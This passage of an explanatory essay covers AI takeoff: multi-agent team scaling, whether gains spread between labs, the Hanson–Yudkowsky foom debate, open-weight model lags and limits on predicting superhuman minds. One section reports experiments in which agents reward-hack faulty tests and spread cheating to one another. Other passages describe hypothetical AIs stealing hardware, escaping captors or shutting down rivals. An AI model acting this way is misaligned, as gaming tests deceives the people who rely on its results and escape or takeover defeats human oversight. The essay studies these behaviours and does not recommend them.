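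*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) applies the idea to agents instead of services. It describes a "patchwork" AGI, a group of agents with complementary skills, none of which is generally intelligent alone. The agents might form something like a company, or trade in markets where prices convey information that no participant has in full. General intelligence would then appear in the group before it appeared in any single agent.

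In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) examine how AI could get from human level to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which they roughly define as AI that is more intelligent and capable than large organisations of people. A single machine as good as the best human scientist would not meet this definition, but a well-run organisation of such machines might. They estimate that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year. If that continued for a decade, about ten billion AI instances could run for every one that can run today, which is more than the number of people alive.

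They distinguish four routes to superintelligence: more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, groups of agents, and recursive improvement. The last two are separate because each could work without the other. A company could assemble a superhuman organisation from models that never improve, and a single line of models could improve without being organised into a group. But the routes can also run at the same time, and progress on one may speed up another.

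Genewein and colleagues describe a process that combines the two, which they call cooperative recursive improvement. Specialisation frees up resources to run more agents, and a larger group can specialise further. As a human example, they say Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food, even with access to every scientific text.

They give no equation for this loop, but the growth equation can describe it. Suppose N agents produce output proportional to N^s, and all of it pays for more agents at a constant price. Then dN/dt = kN^s, where s corresponds to the exponent p. If each doubling of the group made every agent 10 percent more productive, s would be about 1.14 and growth would be hyperbolic. If it made them 10 percent less productive, s would be about 0.85 and the percentage growth rate would fall as the group expanded.

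The route therefore depends heavily on whether each member contributes more or less as a group grows. Genewein and colleagues think capability might rise in proportion to a group's size or faster, but consider it an open question how much identical models can benefit from working together. They note that the gains in today's groups often come from working in parallel rather than from specialisation.

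### Which tasks reward extra agents

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the benefit of using several agents depends mostly on how well a task divides. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, keeping the computing budget equal. In financial analysis, where agents can work on the parts separately, teams with a coordinator scored 80.8 percent higher than a single agent. In web research, teams whose members talked directly to one another scored 9.2 percent higher. In a planning game where each step constrains the next, every kind of team scored lower than a single agent, by 39 to 70 percent.

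The equal budget explains some of these losses, because a team that uses part of its budget on messages has less left for the task. During a takeoff, extra agents would usually come with extra hardware, so a team could do worse per unit of computing and still achieve more in total.

Kim, Gu and colleagues also found that using a team tended to lower performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45 percent of the time. If so, better models would reduce the benefit of teams on any given task, though they would also make harder tasks feasible. The 45 percent figure is a rough guide, since their statistical model explained only 37 percent of the variation in results.

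The part of a task that has to run in sequence also limits how much time a team can save (Amdahl's law). *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) describes tests of this law with teams of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Highly parallel tasks generally gained more from larger teams, as the law predicts, but the results also depended on the model.

Combining information seems to be harder for agents than sharing it. In Liu, Yang and colleagues' *Silo-Bench* (2026), between 2 and 100 agents each received part of the data for a calculation and had to agree on the answer. With one of the models, even teams of two lost 15 to 49 percent of the success rate of a single agent that saw all the data. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged 62 percent on simple tasks such as finding the largest number. Its average was 12 percent on tasks such as sorting, where any agent may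 need information from any other, and nobody succeeded at these with 50 or more agents. The agents often had enough information but failed to put it together. (An ordinary sorting program would have no trouble with this, and agents with tools could run one, so the result is about coordination and not about sorting.)

Larger models may not fix poor coordination between agents. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), teams of agents had to gather resources, agree on a site and build on it together. They scored about 6 percent whether the setting was easy, medium or hard. Among models with public weights, larger ones did not reliably do better.

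Results in software development are more encouraging. Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, had agents rebuild programs that they could run but whose code they could not see. Teams of GPT-5.6 models, each with a lead agent and several workers, beat single agents but cost three to seven times as much. The workers helped most during planning, when they explored how the original program behaved before anyone wrote code. A lead that delegated only planning did as well as one that delegated everything, at half the cost. Additional planners kept helping as the team grew, while additional programmers and testers stopped helping beyond four. On a second test, where the agents received the layout of the code in advance, delegating the programming helped most. In both tests, extra agents were most useful at the stage that limited progress.

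This experiment also found a benefit from division of labour. A strong lead with cheap planners achieved 47.5 percent of an all-strong team's improvement for 13.9 percent of the added cost, but cheap programmers made the result worse than what the strong agent produced alone. A mixed team of 17 came within 1.4 points of a team of five strong agents and cost 70 percent less. Cooperative improvement would need savings like these to recur as the group grew.

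### How large a team should be

Adding agents to a single team often helps at first and then hurts. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), accuracy on abstract algebra rose from 60.8 percent with two agents to 72.6 percent with four, then fell to 64.7 percent with eight. That fall may be noise, because the percentages look like fractions of 51 questions, which would make it a difference of four questions. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), most models completed more tasks in total when the number of agents doubled to 20, but efficiency fell from 99.8 to 73.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 95.4 to 46.8 percent for o3-mini. For web development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) suggests that structured coordination can limit such overhead.

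The most informative comparison is between different ways of organizing 100 agents. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 hours on each of 12 difficult tasks, with a program that scored every attempt. The agents worked alone or in teams that shared a forum, and only the best result counted. Ten separate teams of ten beat 100 lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. They also beat a single team of 100 by 8 to 30 percent on all four tasks where both were tested. The table shows five of the tasks, each with its own scoring scale.

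| Task | Average score, one agent | Average score, one team of ten | Best of ten teams against best of 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematical proof | 3.5 | 23.2 | +188% |
| Faster chip code (KDA) | 7.3 | 13.1 | +40% |
| Classifying points in a network | 52.1 | 79.0 | +17% |
| Placing advertisements | 62.0 | 74.3 | +1% |
| Faster chip code (Kimi-Linear) | 0.72 | 1.33 | −8% |

The average advantage over lone agents was 27 percent across all 12 tasks, but about 12 percent without the proof task.

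Wang and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is μ + aσ, where a is 1.54 for ten attempts, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. On the network task, lone agents had a mean of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 82. Teams had a mean of 79.0 and a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of only ten should score about 92. Working together raises the mean, and keeping several separate teams gives several results to choose from. In the last row of the table, the average team was nearly twice as good as the average agent, but lone agents still won because their results varied enough for 100 attempts to include some very good ones.

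A single team of 100 gives up this choice, and its mean score was no higher. Scores fell on all four tasks when the team grew from 64 to 100. The forum posts suggest that copying is a reason. Agents agreed with a named teammate more than three times as often as they disagreed, and in one run six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying helps a small team, but it makes a large one converge on a single approach, as closely connected human groups did in the experiments on cumulative culture. But the evidence on large teams is limited to one to five runs per size. The forum's index also listed only new and unread posts for the teams of 64 and 100, so a better forum might have helped.

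On three tasks, teams with a manager agent that assigned all the work did worse than both ordinary teams and the same number of agents working alone. This is compatible with the success of Samway and colleagues' lead agents, which were compared only with a single agent working alone. It also suggests that an AI manager who talks to every worker, one of the advantages that Genewein and colleagues foresee, could become a bottleneck.

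Adding more agents brings weak returns in all of these arrangements. In Wang and colleagues' model, going from 10 to 100 lone agents adds about 11 points on the network task, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds fewer than 9. In the growth equation, returns this weak would appear as a low λ. But the experiments put all the agents on one task, while an economy or a research laboratory can give new agents new problems, so they don't measure the s that would determine the growth of a whole society of agents. Apparently no one has measured it.

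### Faults that spread through a collective

Agents that learn from one another can also learn to cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The agent could respond honestly, by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the answer the test expected, which the instructions forbade.

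In the first experiment, 7 percent of the agents cheated when they worked alone. When agents could see a teammate's cheat that the shared record marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All the cheaters in the first experiment wrote their own code, so they had copied the idea and not just the text.

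Catching the cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat, even though nearly all the cheats they saw were marked as rejected. A central check seems to help with ordinary mistakes. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that teams of independent agents multiplied errors 17.2 times, while teams with a coordinator multiplied them 4.4 times. Even when a check keeps a bad result out of the final answer, other agents may still learn from it.

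Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters rose from 11 percent to 30 percent in three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12 percent. Warnings were much less effective after a cheat had been accepted into the record, with 82 percent of agents still cheating.

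It is less certain that such faults accumulate from task to task, because the habit of cheating spread easily between agents but did not reliably carry over to a new task. Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39 percent. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

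A collective can also preserve a fault by selecting for it. Suppose each agent working alone has a 7 percent chance of cheating, and the winner is chosen by an automatic test that only a cheating solution can pass. Ten independent attempts will include at least one cheat about half the time, and 100 attempts almost always will. If other agents then build on the winning code, the cheat will stay in their work even if none of them would have cheated themselves.

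## Whether gains stay in one project or spread

Agents on one team can copy a good solution within minutes, but rival companies have reasons to keep their solutions secret. One project could get far ahead if improvements in AI stay with whoever finds them, but no project would get very far ahead if improvements spread quickly, even in a fast takeoff.

### The foom debate

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* contains the best-known exchange on this question. In a long series of blog posts in late 2008 and a live debate in 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom".

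Hanson thought that no single AI would matter much beside the rest of the world. According to Yudkowsky's 2013 summary of his view, which Hanson had not confirmed as fair, no one agent contributes more than a tiny fraction of progress in computer science, and human-level AI would not change that. AI would do a small share of the world's mental work at first and a larger share as it got cheaper, so economic growth would speed up gradually. Hanson still expected the world economy to end up doubling every one to twelve months. The disagreement was therefore more about where growth would happen than about how fast it could eventually become.

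Yudkowsky imagined a single system that gets lasting returns from improving itself. It rewrites its software, or it buys or steals access to far more hardware. By the time these quick gains run out, it is intelligent enough to predict how proteins fold. It then orders custom proteins from online laboratories, uses them to build molecular machines, and makes much faster processors without waiting for chip factories.

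In Yudkowsky's story, one project gains the ability to predict protein structures late in its escape. Ordinary research has already produced that ability, and it soon spread. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem in 2020, although it was a specialised program that could not improve itself, and an academic group published a program nearly as accurate the following year. This counts against the route Yudkowsky described, though a self-improving system could still find another one.

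### Why a lead grows or shrinks

In his 2013 essay, Yudkowsky asks why the leading country isn't far ahead of the second if knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge. He answers that discoveries cross borders. China's economy was growing by about 8 percent a year and Australia's by about 3 percent, because China could easily adopt what others had already worked out. The ancestors of humans did pull ahead of chimpanzees, partly because genetic improvements could not cross between the species.

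He then describes two extreme kinds of takeoff.

| | Extremely local | Extremely global |
|---|---|---|
| AI designs | too different to share improvements | similar enough to trade code and knowledge |
| Leading projects | few | very many |
| Main source of improvement | the system's work on itself | the whole economy of AIs, and published research |
| Discoveries | secret | for sale, since many buyers are worth more than private use |
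| Leads | grow | shrink, as laggards import cheap knowledge |
| Outcome | one AI can restrict all others | much trade and no global coordination |

Yudkowsky leaned towards the local extreme because he expected very high returns to self-improvement, which could outweigh every other factor in the table. If a discovery brought superintelligence within five seconds, no rival would make the same discovery in that time, and its owner would have no reason to sell it. With lower returns, a seven-day lead might still be enough if the leader's abilities jumped during that week and it then shut its rivals down. But open-source chess programs had improved faster because their authors shared algorithms, and this made Hanson's view that takeoff would be distributed seem more plausible to Yudkowsky than before.

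Hanson's view fits today's AI industry better on the similarity of designs. He expected successful techniques to reduce the number of competing approaches, whereas in Yudkowsky's local scenario an AI would find it easier to relearn a dataset than to use another AI's knowledge. Most leading systems are now language models with much in common, and companies can train one on the answers of another. Yudkowsky's local scenario fits better on the number of leading projects. Interconnects, Nathan Lambert's newsletter, counts only four substantive providers of closed models, which customers can use but not download. The market for models that anyone can download is far more crowded, so the industry as a whole resembles neither extreme. Yudkowsky's main assumption, about returns, remains untested because people still direct the improvement loop.

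Gains that spread among AIs may not reach people. Yudkowsky points out that a new cognitive algorithm can't easily be loaded into a human brain. In a global takeoff, humans might resemble a country that bars foreign investment and stays poor while its neighbours grow rich. A distributed takeoff would spread power among more AIs and their owners, but everyone else could still have very little of it.

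### A slightly worse version first

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) gives a different reason to doubt that one project could outgrow the world. A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI first. That version would already transform the economy, and would bring almost as much growth and military strength as the full version. Whoever built the full version would then compete with people who already had something nearly as good.

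The argument assumes that a slightly worse system has slightly smaller effects. Yudkowsky's account of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, shows how this assumption can fail. When each generation of neutrons was smaller than the last, the reaction levelled off. When each was 1.0006 times as large as the last, the reaction kept growing until the team stopped it. In a slightly worse reactor, the reaction would have levelled off instead of continuing to grow. The threshold in AI research, where the returns ratio r passes 1, could be similar.

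However, crossing a threshold need not cause a sudden jump. Fermi's reaction took two minutes to double because a small share of the neutrons arrived late. If the same multiplication had come from the immediate neutrons alone, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, the speed of AI progress just after the threshold depends on how far the loop has passed it and how long each cycle takes. Christiano's argument therefore holds if the loop starts out weak or slow, but not if it is strong and fast from the beginning.

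In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano defines a takeoff as slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. The economy currently takes about 25 years to double, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. A four-year doubling would require growth of 19 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent now. Neither kind of doubling has happened, so his forecast of a slow takeoff is still open. The idea behind the forecast has held up fairly well for AI itself, since useful but weaker language models came before stronger ones. But Christiano also expected weaker systems to radically transform the world before the powerful ones arrived, and world output does not yet show this.

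"Slow" is also a misleading word for Christiano's prediction. Suppose that output grows hyperbolically, so that each doubling takes half as long as the one before. This passes Christiano's test because the economy completes a four-year doubling before it starts a one-year doubling. But the one-year doubling starts only two years after the four-year doubling ends, and the curve reaches infinity two years after that. Tom Davidson's earlier model of takeoff is also continuous, but it takes only about three years to go from AI that can do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by their economic value, to AI that can do all of them. Astral Codex Ten compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep.

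### Three loops and who controls them

The more of the economy an improvement loop runs through, the more people have some control over it. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson and colleagues compare an explosion in software alone, one that also needs better chip technology, and a "full-stack" explosion that also needs AI and robots to build the chips. The odds in the table are their estimates of how likely progress would be to accelerate after full automation. The room for growth is how much effective computing power (hardware multiplied by software efficiency) could increase before reaching physical limits.

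| Explosion | What AI has to take over | Odds | Room for growth | Who has power over it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | research at AI companies | 50% | 10^12-fold | owners of the most chips and the best algorithms, perhaps one company |
| Software and chip technology | also research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | 75% | 10^18-fold | also the chip industry, including in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
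| Full stack | also all work in building and running chip factories | 90% | 10^23-fold | also mining, construction and energy, with a larger role for China and the Gulf states |

Davidson and colleagues call these numbers very rough, and the odds ignore obstacles such as regulation and war. The high odds for the full stack rest on the argument that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. If the robots also improve robot design even slightly, doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. Scarce raw materials could weaken this effect, although in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity.

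The widest loop is also the slowest to start, because new factories take years to build, while a new model for the software loop takes only months. These delays could shrink as AI improves the technology. Davidson and colleagues consider it conceivable that effective computing power could eventually double in about a day, roughly 100 times as fast as it has recently. As evidence that physical production can be that fast, they cite fruit flies, whose populations can double their number of brains in days. This is weak evidence about computer chips, because a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software.

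One scenario combines a narrow loop with wider ones. A software explosion raises efficiency about a thousandfold and then slows, and the chip loops start slowly some time later. One company might get well ahead during the software phase, but it would then need chip makers in other countries to continue. The chip makers' bargaining power would depend on what the company could already do with its thousandfold gain. Spreading the loop over many countries would not necessarily spread power evenly, because a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

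### An economy that explodes when no sector would

Even if the software loop is too weak to sustain itself, it may be strong enough in combination with other loops. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the economy as a network of sectors in which research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. This technological loop operates alongside an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth in the model is explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if the two loops together overcome the diminishing returns to ideas.

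A simpler example shows why the loops can succeed together when each would fail alone. Suppose that AI does all the research on software and chips, and each sector gets a fixed share of the AI workforce. This workforce is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by chip performance. Suppose also that r is 0.6 in both sectors, so each time a sector's technology doubles, it needs about 3.2 times as much research labour to keep its growth rate constant.

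If only software improves, doubling its efficiency doubles the workforce. Software needs a 3.2-fold increase to keep doubling at the same rate, so its growth slows. If chip performance doubles at the same time, the workforce quadruples, which is more than either sector needs, so both speed up. With λ at 1 and a first doubling that takes a year, the fourth takes four years if software improves alone and six months if both improve together.

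In this example, growth accelerates if the two values of r add up to more than 1. The economic loop adds the whole economy's r, about 1/3, to this sum if output is spent on hardware for AI researchers and AI also does the research that raises output. An r of 0.7 for software would be too low on its own, but the total would be slightly above 1.

Partly automating other sectors can also contribute to explosive growth. In a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues fully automate software research and automate only 5 percent of the other sectors, which produces a mathematical singularity within six years. The example above suggests how such a small share could matter. Chip density has had an r of about 5, so if research effort rises with the 0.05 power of AI labour, chips add 0.25 to the sum, enough to push software with an r of 0.8 over the threshold.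 The outcome is sensitive to the value for chips. If it were 2 under AI research instead of 5, chips would add only 0.1, and growth would not explode.

Bottlenecks do not overturn their result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. This condition is demanding, because tasks outside software often require physical work and other people's permission. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that faster progress in models is not the same as faster change in the economy. In its example, someone tells an AI to find and mass-produce a cure for Alzheimer's disease, and the AI pays other AIs to build a data centre, mine the metals for it and construct a power plant. Nearly all of the spending is between machines, so the boom does not have to wait for consumer demand. But the machines still need grid connections and have to deal with property rights, safety rules and human biology.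 The essay predicts very high growth eventually, but is sceptical of a faster-than-exponential takeoff in the wider economy this decade.

This objection is much stronger against the six-year figure than against the condition for explosive growth. Slow deployment delays each cycle of the loop without necessarily weakening it. But if a chip factory alone takes years to build, only a few full cycles fit into six years, and a mathematical singularity would require the cycles to keep getting shorter.

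This kind of explosion would be distributed, because no sector could produce it alone, but growth would still be hyperbolic. One very large company might run several of the sectors, but the feedback loop would still depend on chips, energy and customers from across the economy.

### How far behind the followers are

The spread of AI capabilities is easiest to measure with *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago the best publicly available closed models reached the scores that open models have now. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

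Such lags have been short for some time. At release, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days. Epoch AI found that the lag on its Capabilities Index has averaged four months, or 8 points, since January 2026.

The lag is longer for some abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in cybersecurity as of October 2026, and at about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The measured lag also depends on whether the test is public. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of roughly four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. One likely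 reason is that developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the three-month figure may understate the lag.

In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Both can be true because a model can catch up on general tests while remaining behind in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's October estimate is at the low end of Amodei's range.

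The followers stay this close with much less hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. One method that helps them is *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The leader may have tried a hundred ideas to find one that worked, and a follower can learn from the finished model's answers without repeating the ninety-nine failures. The investment firm Sequoia Capital describes this as turning part of an expensive discovery process into a cheaper learning problem. It also credits Chinese companies with excellent researchers, substantial computing power and strong models of their own, so distillation explains only part of their success.

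Some companies share their models deliberately. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Moonshot could let other organisations run the model on their own machines by publishing the weights. This fits Yudkowsky's global scenario, in which an innovation is worth more when many people use it. But it also shows that software spreads more easily than the hardware needed to run it.

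Distillation works only if followers have access to the stronger model's outputs. A company that used its best system solely for its own research would give them nothing to copy, and Raschka's measure of the lag would not include that system. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, from Interconnects, raises the possibility that closed companies could also pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. The short lags of 2026 are good evidence that gains spread when companies sell access to their best models, but much weaker evidence about a software explosion inside a company that keeps its best model to itself.

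### The same lag, a larger gap

Even if the lag never changes, the leader's advantage grows when progress accelerates. If ability doubles every D months, a follower m months behind trails by a factor of 2^(m/D). The table applies this formula to lags of 3 and 6.5 months, roughly those measured for general ability and cybersecurity, respectively.

| Ability doubles every | Leader's advantage, 3-month lag | Leader's advantage, 6.5-month lag |
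|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2.1 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 4.5 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 91 times |
| Half a month | 64 times | 8,200 times |

If the leader stays ahead by a fixed amount of time, its advantage in ability is a constant ratio under exponential growth but a rising one under hyperbolic growth. Suppose ability doubles in a year and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. A leader with a three-month lead is 1.125 times as able as the follower at the start, twice as able when three months remain before the leader's curve reaches infinity, and four times as able when one month remains.

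The gap between leader and followers would not grow if the followers' lag shrank as fast as the doubling time. This could happen if AI helped followers copy discoveries as much as it helped leaders make them. But a follower has to wait for the leader's model to become available and then train its own. If those steps kept taking months while discoveries took weeks, the gap would widen.

It might also take the follower much longer than three months to catch up. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the follower's level from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The two are equal if the follower improves as fast as the leader did. But suppose the leader automates its research and doubles its ability every month, while the follower still doubles once a year. A leader three months ahead is then 8 times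 as able as the follower, which will need three years to reach the leader's current level.

If software doubled in ability every day, the fastest rate Davidson and colleagues consider conceivable, it could reach its limit, a 10^12-fold improvement, in about 40 days. A follower 93 days behind would not yet have started when the leader finished. It could then catch up within a few months, unless the leader used that time to stop it, as in Yudkowsky's scenario with the seven-day lead. If ability doubles only once a year, a 93-day lead makes the leader about 19 percent more capable, which would hardly let one company shut down all the others.

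## Human understanding and prediction during a takeoff

If one company could make every possible software improvement in 40 days, its rivals, regulators and the public would have very little time to work out what was happening. On the classical account, they could not work it out at all. This view combines three claims, each of which can be true without the others: that people could not understand the AI systems, that they could not predict what the systems would do, and that they could not forecast the course of events.

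Pinball is easy to understand but hard to forecast. According to AI Impacts, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom grows as large as the disks, so nobody can forecast the path any further ahead, even though no superior mind is steering the ball. Conversely, doctors could predict what aspirin would do for decades before anyone understood how it worked.

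Fast growth alone implies none of the three claims. Bacteria that double every twenty minutes are no harder to understand than bacteria that double every day, and anyone who knew the exact growth equation could calculate the colony's size at any time. But fast growth magnifies forecasting errors. Suppose a forecaster expects a tenfold increase by a certain date, but the true growth constant is 10 percent lower or higher than assumed. The actual increase will be about 8-fold or 13-fold if growth is exponential, and about 5-fold or 100-fold if it follows the simplest hyperbolic curve. Genewein and colleagues warn that under such growth even the median forecast may be of little use for making decisions.

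Takeoff could also surprise people even if AI progress did not accelerate. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, describes a model in which machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year. People struggle to distinguish levels of intelligence far below their own, so they notice little progress until the machines reach the narrow human range, which the machines soon surpass.

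### Vinge's opaque wall

Vinge first ran into the problem as a writer. He once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell rejected it, saying "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." (Vinge's account is quoted in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*.) By 1993, Vinge thought that science fiction writers were running into "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations placed it in the near future.

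Vinge's argument compares how animals, humans and machines solve problems. Animals can invent things, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to try out each change in the real world. Humans can run through the possibilities in their heads, thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations much faster than humans would differ from us as radically as we differ from other animals. Vinge called superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity" and expected that without it there would only be a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. In his argument, superhuman minds cause both the unpredictability and the rapid growth.

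Vinge used "weak superhumanity" to describe a mind that surpasses humans only by thinking faster. He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. One of their days would give the prisoner more than 2,700 years to plan an escape. The masters could not keep up, but given enough time they could follow every step of the plan. A "strongly" superhuman mind would have thoughts that humans could not follow however much time they had. Vinge's case for such a mind rests on the analogy with animals.

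*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* challenged that analogy in 1998. Hanson invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. He himself objected that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of abstract thought, whereas humans can think abstractly about many kinds of mind, including more capable ones. Bostrom added that if nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody would have a reason to try to make it turn out well. Bostrom's argument identifies a bad consequence of the claim but doesn't show that the claim is false. Hanson's objection is stronger, although understanding the general nature of a mind falls well short of following its reasoning.

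Vinge replied with a much more modest claim, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress qualitatively less understandable than those of the past. This claim is easier to defend, and it leaves room for partial knowledge. Vinge had already made predictions about life after the singularity in 1993. Among them were that strongly superhuman minds would exchange information far faster than speech allows, and that they might copy and merge parts of themselves.

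### What a chess player can foresee

Chess illustrates what people can still predict about a system that outperforms them. To build a program that played better than they did, Deep Blue's programmers had to give up predicting all of its moves, since anyone who could do that would play as well as the program. But they understood how it chose its moves, and they knew that it would try to win. Yudkowsky calls this state of mind "Vingean uncertainty". As a program gets stronger, people become more confident that it will win, even though they are less sure of its next move.

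Arbital illustrates the difference with an imaginary chess opponent called RandomBlue. In each position, you assign a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. Your predictions for the next move are the same for both players, but you expect Deep Blue to beat you and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a move you didn't expect, you probably missed a reason the move is good, whereas an unexpected move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

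The limit on prediction is practical. A person could in principle work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second, so a person checking one position per second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. The limit disappears in simple games such as noughts and crosses, where nobody can play unpredictably well because people already know the best strategy.

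This refutes the idea that people can know nothing about minds greater than their own, but chess is a favourable example because the rules are fixed and there is only one opponent, whose goal is known. Arbital argues that some knowledge remains even when the goal is unknown. Someone who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could guess that it moved electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. Similarly, people might predict that a very capable AI would acquire energy and computers, but they still wouldn't know what would happen to everything else, just as a chess spectator can be sure that the stronger player will win without knowing whether a particular pawn will survive. If several such systems had conflicting goals, even the winner would be hard to predict.

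### Infinity on paper

People need not stop understanding events on the date when a growth curve reaches infinity. Sandberg lists nine meanings of "singularity" and separates the prediction horizon from infinite progress, which few people, if any, consider plausible. Sandberg also quotes Johansen and Sornette, who wrote that mathematical singularities are "not present in reality but foreshadow an important transition or change of regime".

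The date therefore marks where the model fails, and the equation can't be used to predict what will take over by then or whether people will understand it. People might lose track of events long before the date, or never. One population model that Sandberg reviews never reaches infinity but can still switch very quickly from one pattern of growth to another.

### An explosion seen from inside and outside

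In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist who later co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, asks whether anyone would notice an intelligence explosion. He imagines a society of intelligent programs living in a virtual world and compares what its inhabitants would experience with what ordinary humans would see.

Suppose first that a fixed amount of matter becomes ever more efficient computing hardware. Humans outside might record what the programs do and study it in slow motion, but they would fall ever further behind. If the society of programs ran 1,000 times as fast as ours, humans would need almost three years to watch one day's recording at normal speed. Later, they would no longer be able to record the programs and could measure only coarse statistics. Hutter adds that efficient programs would compress their information, and since perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable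 from random noise, the most intelligent society might look like noise to an outsider.

If the programs used the extra computing power to speed up themselves and their virtual surroundings equally, the only change they would notice is that the outside world seemed to slow down. If they used it to add more inhabitants, no individual would become more intelligent. The society as a whole might, just as ant colonies seem more intelligent than ants, but Hutter doubts that adding inhabitants would raise its intelligence indefinitely. An intelligence explosion might therefore be unobservable from inside or outside the virtual world.

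The argument works best for AI systems sealed off from the world, which today's systems are not. Companies build them to produce software, drugs and research that other people use, so outsiders would see the products even if they could not follow the thinking. The systems would also notice that they had become faster, because they have to wait for experiments and chip factories that would not speed up with them. A compressed file looks like noise only to someone who lacks the program to unpack it, so whether outsiders could read the record would depend partly on whether the systems had a reason to translate it.

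If intelligence has an upper limit and humans are already close to it, greater minds would differ from human minds mainly in speed and information, and people could understand slow-motion recordings of them. Hutter doubts that humans are this close to the limit but cannot rule it out. He expects that if computers kept taking up more energy and space, competing with the programs for resources would be a more urgent problem for people than understanding them.

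### Living inside systems that nobody understands

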